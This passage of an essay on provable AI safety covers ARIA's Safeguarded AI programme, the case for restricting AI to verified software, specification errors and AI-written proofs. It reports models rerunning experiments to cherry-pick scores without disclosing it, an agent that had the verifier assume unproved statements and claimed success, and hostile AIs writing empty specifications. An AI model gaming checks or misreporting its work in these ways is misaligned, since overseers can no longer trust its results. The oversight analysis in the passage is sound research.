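Intermediate specifications may be useful. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a machine could refuse any DNA that codes for a protein that might help a virus do so. Applying this rule would require predicting how pairs of molecules interact rather than how whole bodies respond. Scientists can't yet make those predictions nearly reliably enough. The rule would also block some valuable gene therapies, and it would not cover toxins or a virus that kills crops.

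Whichever rule the machine follows, its buyer also has to know that the proof applies to the machine in the laboratory, since someone could have replaced a chip after the inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, so that an altered machine could no longer authenticate as the original. That protection depends on a model of what tampering looks like.

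### Protecting the targets

Supporters of provable safety point out that engineers can design physical systems, as well as programs, so that the important properties are easy to prove, rather than working only with what already exists.

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a deeper theory of civil engineering has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. An AI that designs a bridge could attach a machine-checked proof that the design follows all the engineers' rules, which would save a lot of checking and catch real mistakes. The rules themselves would still come from experience with steel, rivers and traffic, and people would trust them because of that experience.

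Design can also change what needs to be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro want to make infrastructure safe even against a hostile AGI. For a water-pumping station, the theorem would be that no outside message can make the pumps exceed their limits. The specification only has to describe what the pumps should do, not the attacker's goals or harm in general. This is close to what HACMS achieved with its quadcopter, and it is the most convincing use of proofs in any of these proposals.

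Protecting particular systems leaves open every route to harm that avoids them. An AI could persuade people to act for it, or use unverified equipment. To close these routes, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard requiring all sufficiently powerful hardware to check proofs before running code. Proofs about chips cannot establish that governments can agree on such a standard and enforce it, including on chips people already own, so the proposal has to assume this as well.

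### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple's original plan also depended on international agreement. A successful demonstration was supposed to convince governments and AI companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In the plan's simplified game-theoretic model, they could all rationally agree to this if they had to wait less than 15 years for unrestricted AI and the safeguarded systems delivered at least 5% of its value in the meantime.

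In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which was due to receive £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so there was little point in paying a team to develop abilities that ordinary AI models would probably soon have. The programme would instead expand its tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, and might demonstrate them on a verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

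ARIA next changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned round of funding for physical systems such as grids to concentrate on cybersecurity. It let existing projects finish, including one whose researchers had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to build mathematical models of its supply chains. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a reason for the change that is unrelated to the mathematics. The original applications were meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, at a time when it seemed possible that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available. According to the page, progress since then had disproved that hypothesis.

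Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software, a field where specifications are unusually easy to write. A firewall, for example, handles messages in formats that people invented, so a model of its inputs can be exact, while a model of the weather can't. The programme hasn't produced the working demonstration that was supposed to persuade everyone, but this doesn't refute the original idea, since nobody built a gatekeeper for a national grid and saw it fail.

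The thesis is also cautious about the grid itself. Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and suggests looking for certificates instead. Suppose x measures how far the grid is from its target frequency, and f(x) is where it will be a second later. A certificate is a function V that never increases:

$$V(f(x)) \le V(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

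If the controller halves the error every second, V(x) = x² works, because (x/2)² is a quarter of x². The inequality guarantees that the error never exceeds its starting size, without anyone having to trace the grid's behavior over time. For a complicated system, researchers can train a second neural network to serve as V and have a verifier check the inequality, which could make proofs about neural controllers much more practical. But f comes from the world model, so if the model is wrong about the grid, the certificate is wrong too.

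Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The thesis therefore calls for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and for ways to settle on specifications that the affected public would endorse. These are research goals that the programme doesn't claim to have met.

In August 2026, ARIA reorganised its research into seven broad areas, moving Safeguarded AI from Mathematics for Safe AI to an area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* says the reorganisation leaves every live programme unchanged. A note with the old area's founding document, Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), says the document's beliefs still hold, so the move is not evidence for or against gatekeepers.

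The programme opened a rolling call for cybersecurity projects in September. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central red-teaming partner will try to break each verified system. The partner may find faults in the specifications as well as the code, as the Red Team did in HACMS.

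## Is it safe to restrict AI to writing verified software?

ARIA now concentrates on secure software, where specifications are easier to write than for power grids or human bodies. A more radical idea is to let a powerful AI produce only verified software, without sending messages, controlling machines or giving advice. People would receive each program with a proof and decide what to do with it.

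The argument for this restriction has four steps:

1. The AI can output only programs, each with a specification and a proof.
2. A simple checker discards any program whose proof fails.
3. So every program that people receive meets its specification.
4. So every program that people receive is safe to run.

The restriction has real attractions. A checker can be a few hundred lines long, and it gives the same verdict whether the AI is honest or not. It also makes it harder for the AI to talk anyone into anything. (Somebody would have to strip out the comments and rename the variables, since an AI could write messages there.)

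Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 without the further premise that no program meeting an acceptable specification can do harm. The checker doesn't establish that premise.

### Programs that would pass

Code for training models would easily meet this requirement, since the AI could prove a theorem about it like Certigrad's. The user would then choose the data and the loss, which are enough to make a model dangerous even when the code is correct. The restriction also wouldn't apply to the new model, which could write phishing emails or advice about poisons. Extending the restriction to trained models would prevent anyone from using the code to train a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers don't come with proofs.

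A faster version of an existing program is a more awkward case, because its specification looks completely harmless. For every input x, the new routine must give the same output as the old one:

$$\text{fast}(x) = \text{slow}(x).$$

The new routine's outputs then have every property of the old routine's outputs, so if the old routine never produced anything harmful, the new one won't either. Even a careful reviewer might find no missing clause in this specification.

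For example, suppose a program has to multiply three tables of numbers, A, B and C. A and C have 10,000 rows and 100 columns, while B has 100 rows and 10,000 columns. Since (AB)C = A(BC), the program can start with either AB or BC. Starting with AB takes about 20 billion multiplications in total, while starting with BC takes about 200 million. The answers are identical apart from rounding, and the proof is one line of algebra. TorchLean's attention theorem is also an equality between two ways of computing something.

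The equality doesn't mention cost, which in this example has fallen by a factor of 100. Cost determines how large a model a developer can train. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each piece of text, a model with N parameters and 100 pieces of text per parameter takes 600N² operations to train. Suppose one routine accounts for 60% of the training time, and an AI supplies a version that is four times as fast. Training then takes

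$$0.4 + \frac{0.6}{4} = 0.55$$

of the time it took before. With the same chips and the same number of weeks, the developer can afford about 1.8 times as many operations, and therefore √1.8 ≈ 1.35 times as many parameters. A model that would have had 100 billion parameters can have 135 billion.

Programmers have been finding such improvements for decades, and one alone is nothing to worry about. But a powerful AI might find many, and the checker would accept them all. If ten improvements each halved the cost of training, the same budget would buy 1,024 times as many operations, enough to train a model 32 times as large.

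AI models already do some of this work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes their attempts to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Part of the speedup from Anthropic's model Fable came from optimizer fusion, which combines many small GPU operations into fewer large ones. In principle, this leaves the trained network unchanged apart from rounding, so an equality proof could cover it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their speedup by cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. That changes the network, so an equality proof would fail, though the new code could still be verified against a specification that included the shorter schedule.

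The restriction is also meant to keep the AI a tool that answers requests rather than an agent that acts. Hatfield-Dodds considers this distinction unstable, arguing that the only difference is "a trivial for-loop". As soon as a tool exists, he expects someone to ask it for the best next action as robot commands and connect its output to a robot.

Here is that loop. Let f be a model that predicts a suitable next command from the history h of everything so far. At each step t, the program does the following:

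$$a_t = f(h_t), \qquad o_t = \text{result of running } a_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The AI could prove that this program sends each command exactly once, in the right order, and stops when the user presses a button. These properties are useful, but the theorem is the same whatever model f is. The same loop maintains a computer network if f predicts what a careful administrator would type next, and breaks into one if f predicts what a hacker would type.

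The loop is enough to refute step 4, but it adds little danger in practice because any competent programmer can write one in a few minutes. The faster routine is more worrying because the AI may be the first to find it. None of these examples requires a malicious AI or user. Honest companies write training code, faster routines and agent loops every day, and together these make up a good part of the software for building a more capable agent.

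Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that the restriction would be uncompetitive. He doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, a company that needs to recognise pedestrians will train a network anyway, perhaps with the verified training code.

### AI research is largely programming

These examples matter more because researchers carry out most AI research in code, and AI now writes much of that code. At Google, the share of new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. At OpenAI, researchers use the model GPT-5.6 Sol for everything from debugging and speeding up training systems to running experiments. Sol also carried out the later stages of another model's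 training from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

AI can write most of the code without making most of the progress, and it is harder to tell how much it speeds up research. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them alone.

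METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

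Inventing new methods still seems to be much harder for AI than programming. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this by asking models to match a human discovery they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

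On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method made training considerably slower, and when Owen and Bye compared runs of similar length and excluded tricks outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. For example, if a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the best of ten runs will score about 53 on average. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

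A proof would not have exposed this. Both models could have proved that their code implemented the method they described, but it takes experiments to show whether a method makes models better. The restriction would slow this research down, because an AI that outputs only programs has to wait for people to run its experiments and report back, unless somebody used a verified loop to do the reporting.

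The test covered only one discovery and allowed no human help. Newer models that had probably seen the technique in training also failed to match it fully, which suggests that carrying out ideas is still difficult too. But Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. If a restricted AI couldn't transform AI research today, that would be because of its limited ability, not because of the proofs attached to its programs.

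### Who writes the specification?

In the scheme so far, the AI writes both the program and its specification. This makes step 3 almost worthless against a hostile AI, which could attach a specification that every program meets, such as "the output equals itself". Even an AI that is trying to help can get a specification wrong.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It asked AI agents to write specifications, rather than solutions, for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The agents wrote the specifications for Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust.

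One example in the paper is finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the right answer for 20 is position 1. A specification that requires only a position containing 20 also allows position 3, so a verifier could certify a wrong program. Another mistake is a precondition that each number must be larger than the one before. This excludes the example list, so a proof would guarantee nothing about it.

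Agarwal and colleagues made the specifications executable so they could test them like programs. They used Codeforces' own tests along with "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. The agents often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program.

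Newer models probably do better, but passing every test doesn't show that a specification is right. The scores kept falling as the researchers added more tests. When they had a language model judge the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Larger programs are also more likely to contain a wrong specification. If a program has 20 parts and each specification has a 78% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is less than 1%.

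Most requests are described less carefully than competition problems. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one copy of the 2 or dropping both. A proof can't settle which the user wanted, and Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. Expert reviewers gave a "strong" rating to an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required only that everything in the result be in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always meets that requirement, just as it met the first specification of sorting. An automated check found the gap by changing correct outputs into incorrect ones and testing whether the specification still accepted them.

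Lahiri argues that turning people's intentions into checkable statements is now the main problem in making AI-written software reliable, and that AI can help with this. For example, a system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The developers only had to answer a few questions, but the study was small and used benchmark problems.

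This makes software more reliable, but it doesn't stop people from using the software to cause harm. For example, TiCoder would also help someone write faster matrix multiplication code to train a model that designs viruses.

### Agents that write proofs for real software

Two papers by Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, show how well the earlier steps of the argument work in practice. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote cryptographic and networking software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The verifier proved all 49,280 small statements that made up the proofs. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of a junior developer's work. From that single comparison, Philipp estimates that using the agents cut human working time by a factor of 20 to 40.

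But several errors got through. FrodoKEM comes in different sizes, and the agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Test cases from the FrodoKEM designers caught this error. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields when computing encryption keys. A test against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, exposed the mistake. The connection seemed to open normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Philipp's proofs for these modules were all still valid, because they ruled out faults such as overflows but did not cover what the modules were supposed to compute.

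The agent also cheated when it couldn't prove some statements, telling the verifier to assume them and then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, it began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. A checker can reject all assumptions, but it has to allow some exemptions because verified code must connect to unverified things like network hardware.

Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) tries to remove the need to trust the agents. It starts from a weakness in Verus, which relies on a solver for much of its reasoning. The solver looks for a way to satisfy a set of conditions, and if it reports that there is none, Verus accepts the proof. A wrong report can therefore lead Verus to accept a false theorem, and the report contains nothing a person could inspect.

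The remedy is to make the solver output a proof of its answer. Suppose the conditions are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If x is false, the first condition makes y true, which breaks the second. If x is true, the third condition makes y true, which breaks the fourth. So the four conditions can't all hold. A small program can check these steps regardless of how the solver found them.

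Philipp's agents wrote certificate checkers and proved them sound. For most kinds of certificate, they wrote two separate versions. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers from 20 Rust packages. The project also found faults in three existing proof checkers and in five solvers, including z3, which Verus uses.

In this system people review only the specifications. Once they approve one, the software blocks the implementing agents from changing it. Philipp tested the defences with planted attacks. The verified checkers let none through, but the tools that enforced the process did in six places, which he then fixed. An earlier version of one checker still passed verification after its final messages were swapped so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate.

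This is good evidence that people can get trustworthy proofs from untrustworthy agents, which supports steps 2 and 3. Philipp says that freezing a specification protects it from tampering but doesn't make it correct. A specification for a faster training routine could go through the whole process even if every defence worked perfectly.

### Repairing the argument

Step 4 would be much more plausible if people had to approve every specification, but this would take a lot of time. If AI agents write 10,000 verified programs a day and a reviewer can properly study ten specifications in that time, 1,000 reviewers are needed. Better tools would certainly help, and Ammann hopes they will let a small team audit the work of a much larger number of agents. But reviewers also have to ask what a routine is for. If they check only whether a specification is faithful, they will approve the faster routine,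 because its specification is perfectly clear.

In a separate review before a program's release, reviewers could ask who wanted it, what data and machines they would use it with, and what else it would make possible. This addresses the problem directly, and it is the only one of these repairs that could distinguish a hospital's training run from a terrorist's. But it is slow, and people can lie about their purposes. General-purpose routines are the hardest to judge, because weather forecasters and weapon designers use the same matrix multiplication. Once a faster algorithm is public, reviewers can't withdraw it, even if they reverse their decision.

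Developers could instead let accepted programs run only under proved limits on computation, memory and network access. An agent loop might stop after 50 commands until a person restarts it. For training, the limit has to apply to the total computation across all machines, because otherwise someone could divide a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations among six million programs that each stay within 10¹⁸. Someone would have to keep lowering this limit as faster training methods appeared. The limit would also block large climate and drug simulations.

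The most practical fix is probably a short list of permitted kinds of program, with specifications that people have studied carefully and can reuse. Programs that read common file formats would be a good start, since the unproved archive reader in lean-zip shows how easily such code goes wrong. A strict list might have to leave out even an AI-written successor to the verified compiler CompCert, because a compiler that makes programs faster while preserving their behaviour also speeds up training code. The list would also exclude most scientific software, so the people running the AI would be under constant pressure to expand the list.
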